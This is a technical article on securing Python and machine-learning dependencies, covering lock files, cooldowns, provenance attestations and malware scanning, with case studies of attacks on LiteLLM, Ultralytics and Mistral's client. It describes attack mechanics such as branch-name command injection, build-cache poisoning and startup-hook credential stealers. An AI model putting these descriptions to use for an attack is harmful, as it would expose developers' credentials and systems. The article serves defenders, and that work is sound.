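AI projects have a locking problem that most Python projects don't. PyTorch's developers publish one build for machines without a GPU and others for different versions of CUDA. A wheel's filename includes the operating system, processor and Python version it supports, but not the GPU, so an installer cannot pick the right build from the name. The developers therefore keep the builds on separate indexes and give them labels such as `2.9.0+cpu` and `2.9.0+cu128`. A requirement for `torch==2.9.0` accepts either, so the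 version number doesn't identify a single file, even when no attacker is involved.

Suppose a researcher creates the lock file on a laptop, and it records the CPU build of PyTorch. On a GPU server, the same lock file installs a build that cannot use the GPU. If the server takes PyTorch from the CUDA index instead, the hash check fails, and somebody in a hurry will be tempted to switch off hash checking.

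It is better to keep one lock file for each type of machine, for example `pylock.cpu.toml` and `pylock.cu128.toml`. uv can also hold both builds in a single lock file if the project declares them as alternatives:

```toml
[project.optional-dependencies]
cpu = ["torch==2.9.0"]
gpu = ["torch==2.9.0"]

[tool.uv]
conflicts = [[{ extra = "cpu" }, { extra = "gpu" }]]

[tool.uv.sources]
torch = [
  { index = "torch-cpu", extra = "cpu" },
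  { index = "torch-gpu", extra = "gpu" },
]

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "torch-cpu"
url = "https://packages.example.com/torch-cpu/simple/"
explicit = true

[[tool.uv.index]]
name = "torch-gpu"
url = "https://packages.example.com/torch-cu128/simple/"
explicit = true
```

A GPU server then installs with `uv sync --locked --extra gpu`. The team has to test both sets because the GPU build installs NVIDIA packages that the CPU build does not need, and a flaw or malicious release in one of those would affect only the servers.

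### How a cooldown works

A lock file protects a team only until somebody refreshes it and the installer picks new versions.

Update bots can bring a malicious version into a project within minutes. GitHub's Dependabot watches for new versions and opens a pull request (a proposed change) for each one. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot committed one of them to a public repository five minutes after the upload. At least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version. Of the 527 upgrades that GitGuardian could still examine, 313 had gone onto a branch without a pull request.

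A cooldown gives others time to find malware in a release before the installer or bot accepts it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update bot Renovate introduced a similar delay in 2019 for a different reason. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had already upgraded.

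| Tool | Three-day cooldown | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D` in `pip.conf` | Version 26.1, April 2026 |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "3 days"` in `uv.toml` | Version 0.9.17, December 2025 |
| Dependabot | On by default; `default-days` changes it | Default since July 14, 2026 |

The cooldown setting can go under `[install]` in pip's configuration file, as in PyPI's example, or under `[global]`, which also covers `pip lock`. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine, so that it applies even when people forget. The cooldown is specified in whole days. When Willison asked for versions of LLM at least four days old, pip gave him 0.30 and skipped 0.31, which he had released three days earlier.

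A wrong setting can fail silently. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot ignored the line and did not delay any updates.

Teams that use a private package index also need to check that it supplies upload times, because pip and uv use each file's upload time to apply the cooldown. PyPI supplies these times, but some private package servers have not. uv treats a file without an upload time as too new, so a team that routes everything through such a server may be unable to install anything with uv. The team will probably want to remove the cooldown, but the proper fix is to update the server.

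Cooldowns protect build tools less well. Nesbitt, who surveyed cooldowns across package managers, notes that Dependabot calculates the age of GitHub Actions, the reusable steps of automated builds, from the date of the commit behind a tag, not the release date. An action released yesterday with a tag from 100 days ago therefore passes a seven-day cooldown. The attackers who tampered with Trivy used movable tags, so teams should pin build actions to a commit hash.

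Cooldowns were still uncommon in the spring of 2026. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 of them (9%) had adopted one by the end of April. Most of the adopters whose reasons are known cited security, often after a warning from an automated checker. The most common delay was seven days, perhaps because the checker zizmor flags anything shorter. Dependabot has since introduced a default three-day cooldown for every project on github.com that had not chosen its own setting.

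### Evidence from past attacks

The best-known argument for cooldowns comes from William Woodruff, a security engineer who in November 2025 examined ten prominent supply-chain attacks. In eight of them, the malicious version was available for less than a week. InfoQ quotes him as saying that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one of the ten.

Woodruff examined only ten cases, chosen for their prominence. Attacks on popular packages probably come to light sooner than attacks on obscure ones, because more potential victims might notice something. No such list can include undiscovered attacks. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, agrees with Woodruff only that cooldowns are easy, and doubts that they are a real solution to malicious dependencies.

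A larger study supports short cooldowns. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of 15 existing packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted longer than 2.5 days. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. Three days would have worked as well as seven in this sample, since the one remaining release has no known removal time.

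The 41 releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because nine of them came from one incident. Waiting one day would have been enough in 10 of the 12 incidents. Ten of the incidents were on npm and two on PyPI. Santos-Grueiro also included only incidents with a public report that named the malicious versions and blamed stolen credentials, so this sample too favours attacks that somebody noticed and explained.

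GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews a larger set of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. It says a cooldown could have filtered out most of them but gives no count, so it adds little to the other two.

Santos-Grueiro left out attackers who control a project's own release process, and GitHub likewise warns that cooldowns do little against a compromised build system. The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM was of this kind, yet a cooldown would still have worked. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) puts publication at about 11:40 UTC and PyPI's freeze at 13:23, about 1 hour 43 minutes later. Whether a cooldown works depends on how soon somebody notices the malware, however the attacker got in.

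These results are for strict cooldowns. A loose cooldown accepts a newer version if no older one satisfies the requirements. The JavaScript installer pnpm behaves this way by default, and becomes strict only when the user sets the cooldown explicitly.

### The chance of catching a malicious release

A short calculation shows how much each habit matters. Let *L* be the time a malicious release stays available, *C* the cooldown and *T* the time between updates. The release is old enough to install, and still there, for a period of *L* − *C*. An environment that updates at a random moment in each interval therefore installs it with probability

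*p* = (*L* − *C*) / *T*,

or zero if the cooldown is at least as long as *L*, and one if the result exceeds one. With *n* independent environments, the chance that at least one installs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The March release of LiteLLM was online for 152 minutes. By this calculation, an environment that updates once a day had a 10.6% chance of installing the malware, and 20 such environments had an 89% chance of at least one infection. The last column of the table uses the longest known removal time in Santos-Grueiro's sample.

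| Habit | One environment, 2 h 32 min | At least one of 20, 2 h 32 min | One environment, 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version every day | 10.6% | 89% | 100% |
| Lock file refreshed weekly | 1.5% | 26% | 36% |
| Weekly refresh, one-day cooldown | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Weekly refresh, three-day cooldown | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that the version requirements allow the malicious release, that nobody updates by hand in between, that the attacker does not publish a second malicious version once the first is gone, and that the environment downloads directly from PyPI. A caching private index could make *L* longer.

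The weakest assumption is that the environments are infected independently. If all 20 start from one image rebuilt nightly, the chance of any infection falls from 89% to 10.6%, but an infected image would put the malware in all 20 at once. The expected number of infected environments is about two in both cases. Real builds also tend to run at fixed times. A build at 02:00 UTC would have missed the March release, while one at 11:00 would have installed it.

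The risk also builds up over time, because a large environment contains hundreds of packages that attackers might hijack. If five of them suffered an attack like LiteLLM's in the same year, an environment that updates daily would have a 43% chance of installing at least one of the malicious releases. Updating weekly would cut this to 7%.

With a three-day cooldown, a malicious release that is removed within three days poses no more risk to a team that refreshes its lock file daily than to one that refreshes it weekly. Daily refreshes bring in ordinary fixes within four days of publication, compared with 3 to 10 days, or 6.5 on average, for weekly refreshes. Weekly refreshes still reduce the risk from a malicious release that stays available longer than the cooldown, and they take less work to review and test. A team that can test automatically should probably refresh daily.

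### When a security fix cannot wait

A cooldown delays urgent fixes as well as malicious releases, since both are new. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that waiting also does not protect against ordinary flaws, because these are in versions that passed any cooldown long ago.

The risk of waiting to update depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure. Good 2026 figures for Python libraries are hard to find, and older averages are a poor guide now that AI tools find flaws and write working attacks much faster. An attacker can give a model the old and fixed versions of a library and ask what the change repairs. A team should assume it has only hours to update software that strangers can reach over the internet.

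AI also shortens the time before a malicious release does damage, so dropping the cooldown is not a solution. Heffner, in *patch fast let it bake*, recommends installing fixes for known flaws at once and letting everything else wait. Heffner also points out that the same automation that delivers a fix within hours can deliver a newly poisoned package.

Dependabot makes this distinction automatically. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) states that security updates still open immediately. However, GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* explains that this works only if the team has switched on Dependabot's security updates. Otherwise, security fixes are delayed along with other updates. The project's own cooldown can also block security updates. Nesbitt says Dependabot overrides it for two JavaScript installers but mentions no such override for pip or uv, so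 Python teams should test whether a security update gets through.

For updates that people make by hand, a team could allow an exception under these conditions:

1. A public vulnerability database lists the installed version as affected and the new one as fixed. Release notes are not enough, because somebody who has hijacked the package can write "urgent security fix" in them.
2. Attackers can reach the flaw in this environment, or are already exploiting it elsewhere.
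3. Somebody other than the requester compares the new files with the old ones and runs the new version in a container without credentials.
4. The approval covers one exact version and its hash, and all other packages stay at their locked versions.

A reasonable deadline for a public model server is 24 hours, with the affected feature switched off in the meantime if possible. A training cluster that takes no input from strangers can usually wait the full three days.

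Not every tool makes a narrow exception easy. pip can lift the cooldown for one command with `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D`, but this also lets in same-day versions of any dependency that the command installs. Adding `--no-deps` prevents that. uv accepts a separate limit for a single package, in this example the image library Pillow:

```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "3 days"
exclude-newer-package = { pillow = "2026-12-02T12:00:00Z" }
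```

The fixed date allows that morning's fix but blocks anything Pillow's publishers upload later. A permanent exemption for Pillow would also allow a hijacked release uploaded next month.

Santos-Grueiro gives a real example of this mistake. One of pnpm's optional rules, separate from its cooldown, refuses releases with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. It blocked axios 0.30.3, a genuine version the maintainers had published by hand. Anyone who responded by exempting axios as a whole also let in 0.30.4, which came from the attacker. Of the public projects that use this rule, 290 exempt whole packages.

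Other package managers avoid such lists. A test release of Rust's Cargo has the user name the exact new version and records that choice in the lock file. Elixir's Hex lifts the cooldown automatically when the locked version has a published flaw. pip would benefit from something similar, since few people will remember to remove an exemption after the emergency.

A three-day cooldown is short compared with the other delays in most runtimes, since many teams leave a working lock file unchanged for months. A cooldown does the most harm when a team treats it as a reason not to check security advisories.

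### If everybody waited

Cooldowns work only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people without a cooldown act as unpaid testers. Their machines are compromised first, and everyone else then learns to avoid the release. If they all adopted cooldowns too, the malware might stay on the index undetected until the waiting period ended.

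The March attack on LiteLLM supports the objection, since the first public warning came from a user whose computer had crashed. If the attackers had written their startup hook correctly, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Outside researchers who work with PyPI also scan new uploads, so victims are not the only people looking for malware. Heffner relays that the security company Socket flagged the malicious axios version about six minutes after publication. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes an automated detector that checked 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, few enough for a person to check by hand. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, though, so this result is weaker evidence about how well the detector catches hijacked versions of established ones.

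Waiting is also far from universal. Many LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version in March, and pip still has no cooldown unless the user sets one. For now, a team that waits three days barely reduces the number of people who would notice an attack.

Attackers may adapt before that changes. Malware that does nothing for its first week would outlast most cooldowns without crashing any computers in the meantime. InfoQ cites a backdoor in a WordPress plugin that lay dormant for eight months before it activated on 400,000 sites. A scanner that reads the code could still find such malware on the first day, so wider use of cooldowns makes scanning more important.

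Paterson would prefer to hold new releases in a queue at the index, where scanners could examine them before anyone installs them. That would end the free-riding and spare each project from configuring its own delay. The Ruby community server gem.coop already does this on a small scale, offering addresses where new packages appear only after 48 hours. Debian, a Linux distribution, similarly keeps new package versions in its unstable branch for 2 to 10 days before they move to testing. A queue at PyPI would need its own fast route for security fixes, and PyPI's small staff would have to decide who may use that route, possibly for thousands of packages.

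A team that delays updates can help detect malicious releases rather than rely entirely on other users being harmed first. It can install each new release of its most important packages as soon as it comes out, in an isolated container with fake credentials, watch which files and network addresses the code accesses, and report anything suspicious to PyPI.

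## Checking who built a package

A matching hash shows that a file is the one the team locked, but not who made it or which source code it came from. Anyone can calculate the hash of a malicious package. A provenance attestation provides some of the missing information. It is a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced a package. On PyPI, attestations depend on an upload method called trusted publishing.

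### Publishing without a stored token

Under the older method, a maintainer creates a token on PyPI and stores it in the project's build service, which presents it with every upload. PyPI points out that a thief can use such a token long after stealing it, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Trusted publishing replaces it with short-lived credentials tied to a named build process. On GitHub it works like this:

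1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository may publish the package and which workflow (a file of instructions for an automated build) it must use. The maintainer can also require a person to approve each release.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that contains the names of the repository and workflow.
3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the registered ones.
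4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

Trusted publishing leaves no PyPI token in the build service for a later intruder to steal. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article about the March attack on LiteLLM, says that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is fair for stored PyPI tokens, but anyone who can change or start the registered workflow can still publish, so the package is only as safe as the project's GitHub accounts.

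The method also works only on certain build services. PyPI lists GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState, but not CircleCI, which LiteLLM was using in March.

### How a workflow signs its packages

PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024, under a Python standard called PEP 740. The signing uses Sigstore, a free public service, so maintainers don't have to guard a signing key.

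The workflow writes a short statement containing the package file's name and SHA-256 hash. It creates a temporary pair of keys and requests a second identity token from GitHub, addressed to Sigstore. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the temporary key to the repository, the workflow and the exact commit. The workflow signs the statement, records the signature in Rekor, a public log that does not let anyone delete entries, and discards the key. The log's timestamp shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid, so people can still check the signature years later.

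PyPI checks the attestation during the upload. The hash must match the file, and the signer must match the trusted publisher that the maintainer registered. PyPI rejects attestations on uploads that use an ordinary token. PyPI cannot check whether the package came from the repository a user expects, so users have to do that themselves.

| Evidence | Who signs | What it contains | Where it is logged | What the user compares |
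|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | Nobody | Fingerprint of the file | Nowhere public | The downloaded file |
| PyPI publish attestation | The publishing workflow | File name and hash, plus a certificate with the repository, workflow and commit | Rekor; PyPI keeps a copy | Repository and workflow with the expected ones |
| SLSA provenance | The build platform | File hash, builder and build inputs | Usually Rekor | Source, inputs and builder with the expected ones |
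| Image signature with a stored key | Whoever holds the key | Digest of the image | Usually Rekor | The signer's public key with a known copy |

### SLSA build levels

A publish attestation identifies the workflow that uploaded a file but contains almost no information about how the file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines a provenance statement that lists what went into a build and which platform ran it. PyPI accepts these statements as well as publish attestations.

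| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project supplies provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the project's own build steps | Tampering by another build, and forged provenance |

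Level 3 includes a rule that one build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses. Attackers planted files this way in their attack on Ultralytics.

The levels do not rate the source code. A level 3 build of malicious source produces a malicious package with excellent provenance.

### A worked check of one package

The package `fast_litellm` speeds up parts of LiteLLM with Rust code. Its PyPI page, Neul Labs' *High-performance Rust acceleration for LiteLLM*, shows that the workflow `publish.yml` in the repository `neul-labs/fast-litellm` released version 0.1.10 through trusted publishing. A team upgrading from version 0.1.0 can use these details to check where the new version came from.

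1. The team looks up the repository it expects, using the project's website or its own records. Copying the name from the new attestation would prove nothing.
2. Somebody downloads the file through a browser. It is a source distribution, so `pip download` might run its build code.
3. They calculate the file's SHA-256 hash and compare it with the one on PyPI, which begins `85aad92a`.
4. They verify the attestation with `pypi-attestations`, a separate command-line tool:

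```
pypi-attestations verify pypi \
  --repository https://github.com/neul-labs/fast-litellm \
  pypi:fast_litellm-0.1.10.tar.gz
```

5. They compare the publisher with that of the version they already use. Neul Labs published 0.1.0 from the same workflow in the same repository. For that version, the file's hash and the hash in the signed statement both begin `f891170d`, as they should.

If every step succeeds, the team knows that this workflow published this exact file, but not whether the code is safe. It also has no evidence that LiteLLM's developers were involved, and despite the package's name, they did not publish it. An attacker who registers a lookalike name can set up a repository and a workflow and get an equally valid attestation.

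A team can save itself the first step next time by recording the expected publisher. The lock file format `pylock.toml` has a place for this:

```toml
[[packages]]
name = "fast-litellm"
version = "0.1.10"

[[packages.attestation-identities]]
kind = "GitHub"
repository = "neul-labs/fast-litellm"
workflow = "publish.yml"
```

If a later update changes the repository, reviewers will see the change in the lock file. Some changes will be legitimate, since projects sometimes move repositories and rename workflows.

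### Few installations involve a check

PyPI reports that about a fifth of file uploads in 2025 used trusted publishing and roughly one in six included an attestation. These figures give more weight to projects with frequent releases, so the share of projects using either feature is probably lower. Comparable figures for machine learning packages are hard to find. According to PyPI, LiteLLM and `telnyx` adopted trusted publishing only after the attacks in March 2026.

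Neither pip nor uv verifies attestations by default, so a missing or unexpected attestation does not stop an installation. A team that wants this protection has to run its own check, preferably on the private index that all packages pass through. It should first confirm that the index keeps attestations, because they cannot be checked there if the server copies only the package files.

Incomplete adoption also makes it hard to write a good rule. In March, the attackers used a stolen token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. A rule that requires attestations would have blocked both, but it would also have blocked LiteLLM's genuine releases at the time, because the project published those with a stored token too. A less strict rule blocks a new version only if it lacks attestations that earlier versions had. That rule would have allowed the malware, since LiteLLM's earlier versions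 had no attestations.

### Ultralytics: one attack with and without attestations

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the maker of popular image-recognition software, had two stages, and provenance would have caught only the second.

Ultralytics was already using trusted publishing when it was attacked. It also had a workflow that started whenever an outsider proposed a change, ran with the project's permissions, and copied the name of the outsider's branch into a shell command. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained a command. Once GitHub ran that command, the attacker could plant files in the project's build cache, which stores files from earlier builds to save time. The release workflow later used that cache and built version 8.3.41 with code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner. The maintainers published 8.3.42 as a clean replacement, but it also contained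 the malware.

Both versions had valid attestations because the project's real workflow had built them. The malicious code was not in the repository, so a reviewer who traced either attestation back to its commit would have found harmless source code.

Two days later the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, without attestations, using a PyPI token that the project no longer needed but had not revoked. A rule rejecting releases without attestations when earlier releases had them would have blocked both versions. Revoking the token when the project changed its publishing method would have prevented the attacker from publishing them. Investigators could also use the attestations to tell immediately which releases had come through the workflow.

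PyPI now tells maintainers to avoid `pull_request_target`, the trigger that Ultralytics used, because it is hard to use securely. PyPI also recommends treating branch names and similar text from outsiders as hostile input.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) lists the improvements: a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing, Docker Hub tags that nobody can move to another image, and signed container images. Dholakia and Jaff had also planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments. In October an attacker got past all of this without stealing a PyPI token.

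Wang traces the attack to May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

On October 10, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token its agents used. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted it, although an agent that only proposes changes needs very few rights. The attacker therefore gained owner-level access to every repository. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check.

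The attacker then added workflows to temporary branches of internal repositories. The workflows ran for about a minute and sent out the secrets available to LiteLLM's build system, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM first suspected that the tokens had leaked through the logs of an internal server, and both Park and Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reported this as unconfirmed. LiteLLM corrected this explanation two days after the attack.

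The attacker first tried to alter the release discreetly, by proposing a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, which they controlled, instead of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. When they could not get the necessary approval, they used the owner's token to switch off the protection and pushed the change directly.

Publishing still required two people. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could release fixes more often, and any two engineers were enough. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times for October 21:

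| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker switches off the protection and redirects the release process |
| 11:39 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it |
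| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images from Docker Hub |

Upwind reported the malware in 27 minutes, but the quarantine came 77 minutes later. Park cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 476 a minute. The rate in March was 783 a minute, though the two counts come from different sources.

### What the malware did

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes the three files that the attacker added to all seven wheels. `cook.pth` was a startup hook with a single line that imported `cook.py`, which stole credentials. The third file, `sitecustomize.py`, also ran at startup, because Python automatically imports a module of that name if it finds one. It started a background process that looked up a server address every hour, ran the stealer again, and then downloaded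 and executed whatever code that server provided.

The stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and login details for AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex. On machines that ran LiteLLM as a shared gateway, it also read the gateway's database, where a company may keep its keys for every model provider. It sent the stolen data to `litellm.dev`, a domain registered eight days earlier. LiteLLM's real domain is `litellm.ai`.

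### What a provenance check would have shown

LiteLLM later wrote that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. Cornelißen concludes that the version's signature and origin looked correct. That fits how trusted publishing works, since PyPI would have received a genuine identity token from the registered workflow. A publish attestation would have contained that workflow's name, a valid signature and the right hash, so the checks in the `fast_litellm` example would all have succeeded.

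The lookalike repository would not have appeared as the publisher, because it only supplied the code. The certificate behind an attestation includes the commit of the release repository, and anyone able to read that commit could have found the changed address. Full SLSA provenance might have exposed the swap more directly if it listed the source repository among the build's inputs and a program compared the name with the expected one, since a person could easily miss the extra hyphen. LiteLLM's description of its new release process had listed SLSA provenance as a future step.

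The container images had the same weakness. LiteLLM signed them with a stored key, and users could check the signature with cosign. One of the commands LiteLLM recommended fetched the public key from its GitHub repository by release tag, which was safe only while the tags were protected. The attacker had organisation owner rights and could have switched that protection off, but did not need to because the release process signed the images for them.

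LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23, and since November 15 it has signed images with temporary keys. This removes a secret that somebody could steal. Temporary keys would not have changed the outcome in October, because the temporary certificate would also have identified LiteLLM's real workflow.

An approval rule helps only if the attacker can't satisfy or remove it. Requiring the physical device would have made the attack harder, but Wang acknowledges that an organisation owner's token could have relaxed that requirement too. A stronger version would put the final approval outside GitHub, where a stolen GitHub token has no effect. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that, as an emergency measure, LiteLLM removed the registries' trusted links to its GitHub organisation. This left the stolen accounts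 unable to publish.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the Mistral client

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that reached OpenAI and Mistral, spread through package indexes in May 2026. According to LiteLLM, TeamPCP published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. These included 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for web developers, and 65 from the automation company UiPath.

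The malicious version of Mistral's Python client, `mistralai` 2.4.6, downloaded a credential stealer and started it in the background. The file was called `transformers.pyz`, a name that would look harmless on a machine used for AI work. In certain regions, the malware also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file on the machine. PyPI quarantined the whole `mistralai` project.

Whether a provenance check can reveal a worm depends on how the worm publishes each release. If it uploads a release with a token stored on a developer's computer, the release has no attestation. If it runs inside a project's release workflow, it can request an identity token just as the workflow does, and its release gets a valid attestation. A worm that spreads through many projects may do both, so users of one infected project might get a warning while users of another do not.

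For `mistralai`, a simpler check would have helped in either case: comparing the PyPI version with the releases in Mistral's repository. Mistral never released a version 2.4.6, so a team that expected a matching release would have had a reason not to install it. A worm with enough access to the repository could create that release too, but this would leave a public trace where the maintainers are likely to see it.

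### Comparing the package with its source

| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Attestation | Malware in the project's public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Poisoned cache in the real workflow | Valid | No |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Old PyPI token | None | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March) | Stolen PyPI token | None, as with earlier genuine releases | No |
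| LiteLLM 1.107.0 (October) | Real workflow, lookalike source | Would have identified the real workflow | No |

If a project normally publishes attestations, provenance exposes uploads that bypass its usual process. If the attacker controls that process, the malicious package gets valid provenance too. In all four rows, however, the published package differed from the project's public source, so comparing the two could have revealed the malware.

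Singh made this comparison file by file for LiteLLM 1.107.0. The source distribution contained one suspicious line, `data = "cook"`, which told the build tool to copy a folder of that name into the wheel. The folder was missing from the source distribution and from LiteLLM's public history, so someone who built the package from that source distribution would not have received the three malicious files. In this case, installing only wheels, which protects against malicious build code, was more dangerous than building from source.

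The comparison also showed harmless differences. The release did not match its own tag, because the tagged commit gave the version as 1.108.0 and the files came mostly from a commit made almost two hours later. Four other configuration files had gained a line about the README, as had the same files in LiteLLM's genuine releases. A rule requiring a perfect match would have blocked version 1.107.0, but also the clean 1.106.2, and people soon learn to override a check that blocks clean releases.

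A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, with the same tools and instructions, gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Outsiders can then check a release by rebuilding it and comparing a single hash. The project first has to eliminate anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, file order and the names of temporary folders. This is fairly easy for a package written only in Python. It is harder for LiteLLM, whose wheels are specific to an operating system and processor, and harder still for GPU libraries that need particular compilers and many hours of computing.

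Independent rebuilding can work without perfect reproducibility. Google's OSS Rebuild project, announced in 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other indexes and ignores known harmless differences when it compares them with the published versions. If a hardened-image supplier had built LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the official repository, its customers would have received a clean package.

The rebuilder must choose the source repository independently, because a rebuilder that copied the repository's address from the hijacked release process would have reproduced the malware. The rebuild also has to finish before anyone installs the package, which is another reason to wait a few days. Customers have to trust the rebuilder's own security unless a second rebuilder gets the same result.

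The October attacker had owner-level access and could have put the malware in the official source, so that packages rebuilt from it would have contained the malware too. They may have preferred a lookalike repository because LiteLLM's developers and everyone who follows the project could have seen a change to its main code. If rebuilding became common, more attackers would have to risk being seen, and users would depend on somebody reading the new code in time.

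## Screening packages and model files for malicious code

In the LiteLLM and Ultralytics attacks, anyone could have found the malware by reading the published files, but few users check files before installing them. Screening tools automate some of this checking by comparing a package's code with a list of suspicious patterns, running the package in a sandbox (an isolated environment that records what it does), or having a language model judge it. People cannot do this screening alone because manual review is slow. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Unveiling Malicious Logic* that labelling every malicious statement in one PyPI package took 75 to 120 minutes.

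### Reading code by rule

GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, looks for patterns such as links to suspicious domains or code that executes other code. Rules like these are quick to apply and point the reviewer to particular lines, but harmless packages often match them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of GuardDog's errors came from its rule about executing code. Some legitimate packages trigger that rule when they run a small file to read their own version number.

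Published detection rates for the same tool can differ enormously. Guo and colleagues report that GuardDog found 94% of malicious packages, with 141 false alarms among 2,394 benign packages. *One Detector Fits All* reports that GuardDog found only 6.6% in a different collection, with false alarms capped at 1% of benign packages. The cap on false alarms probably explains much of the gap.

The detector in *One Detector Fits All* uses a trained classifier instead of fixed rules. It counts features such as encoded strings and calls to 215 sensitive functions, and learns which combinations suggest malware. With the same 1% limit, it found 95% of the malicious packages. The researchers then disguised the malware without changing its behaviour, such as by encoding web addresses or calling functions in unusual ways. The classifier's detection rate fell to 24%, and GuardDog's fell to 1%. Training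 the classifier on disguised examples brought its rate back up to 87%.

The classifier did worse on real uploads than on the laboratory collection. It found 69% of the malicious releases among 122,398 that appeared on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. The laboratory collection probably did not resemble what attackers were uploading by then. Disguise was not the main reason for the drop, because only about a quarter of the malicious packages the classifier caught were disguised.

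A scanner also has to read the whole package. In the packages that Ryan, Ifti and colleagues labelled, 86% of the malicious indicators were in `setup.py`. But among 92 malicious packages that the classifier caught in spring 2025, only 38% had their malicious code there, and 41% had it in files that don't run automatically at installation or import. The malicious LiteLLM wheels had no `setup.py`.

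### Running the package in a sandbox

Running a package in a sandbox avoids the problem of disguised code, since malware has to decode an address before it can connect to it. *eDySec* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 14,271 PyPI packages, half of them malicious. A monitoring program in the Linux kernel had recorded each package's file access, network connections, system calls and extra installations, both during and after installation. A neural network trained on these records reached about 99% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and 99% recall (the share of malware found). Classifying a package took 170 milliseconds, on top of the time needed to run the package.

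The test packages came from the same collection as the training packages, so performance on new attacks may be lower, as it was for the code-reading classifier. A sandbox records only what happens during the run. Installing LiteLLM 1.82.7 would have revealed nothing, because its malware was in the forwarding module, which installation does not run. A team should therefore install the package, restart Python, import each module and leave fake credentials for malware to find. Malware that waits a week or activates only in certain countries may still go undetected.

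### Asking a language model

A language model can consider what code is for, which simple rules cannot. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with five styles of prompt. The models missed few malicious files, but in 51% of the configurations more than half of the alarms were false. Average F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.74 when the prompt contained no examples to 0.23 when it contained a few.

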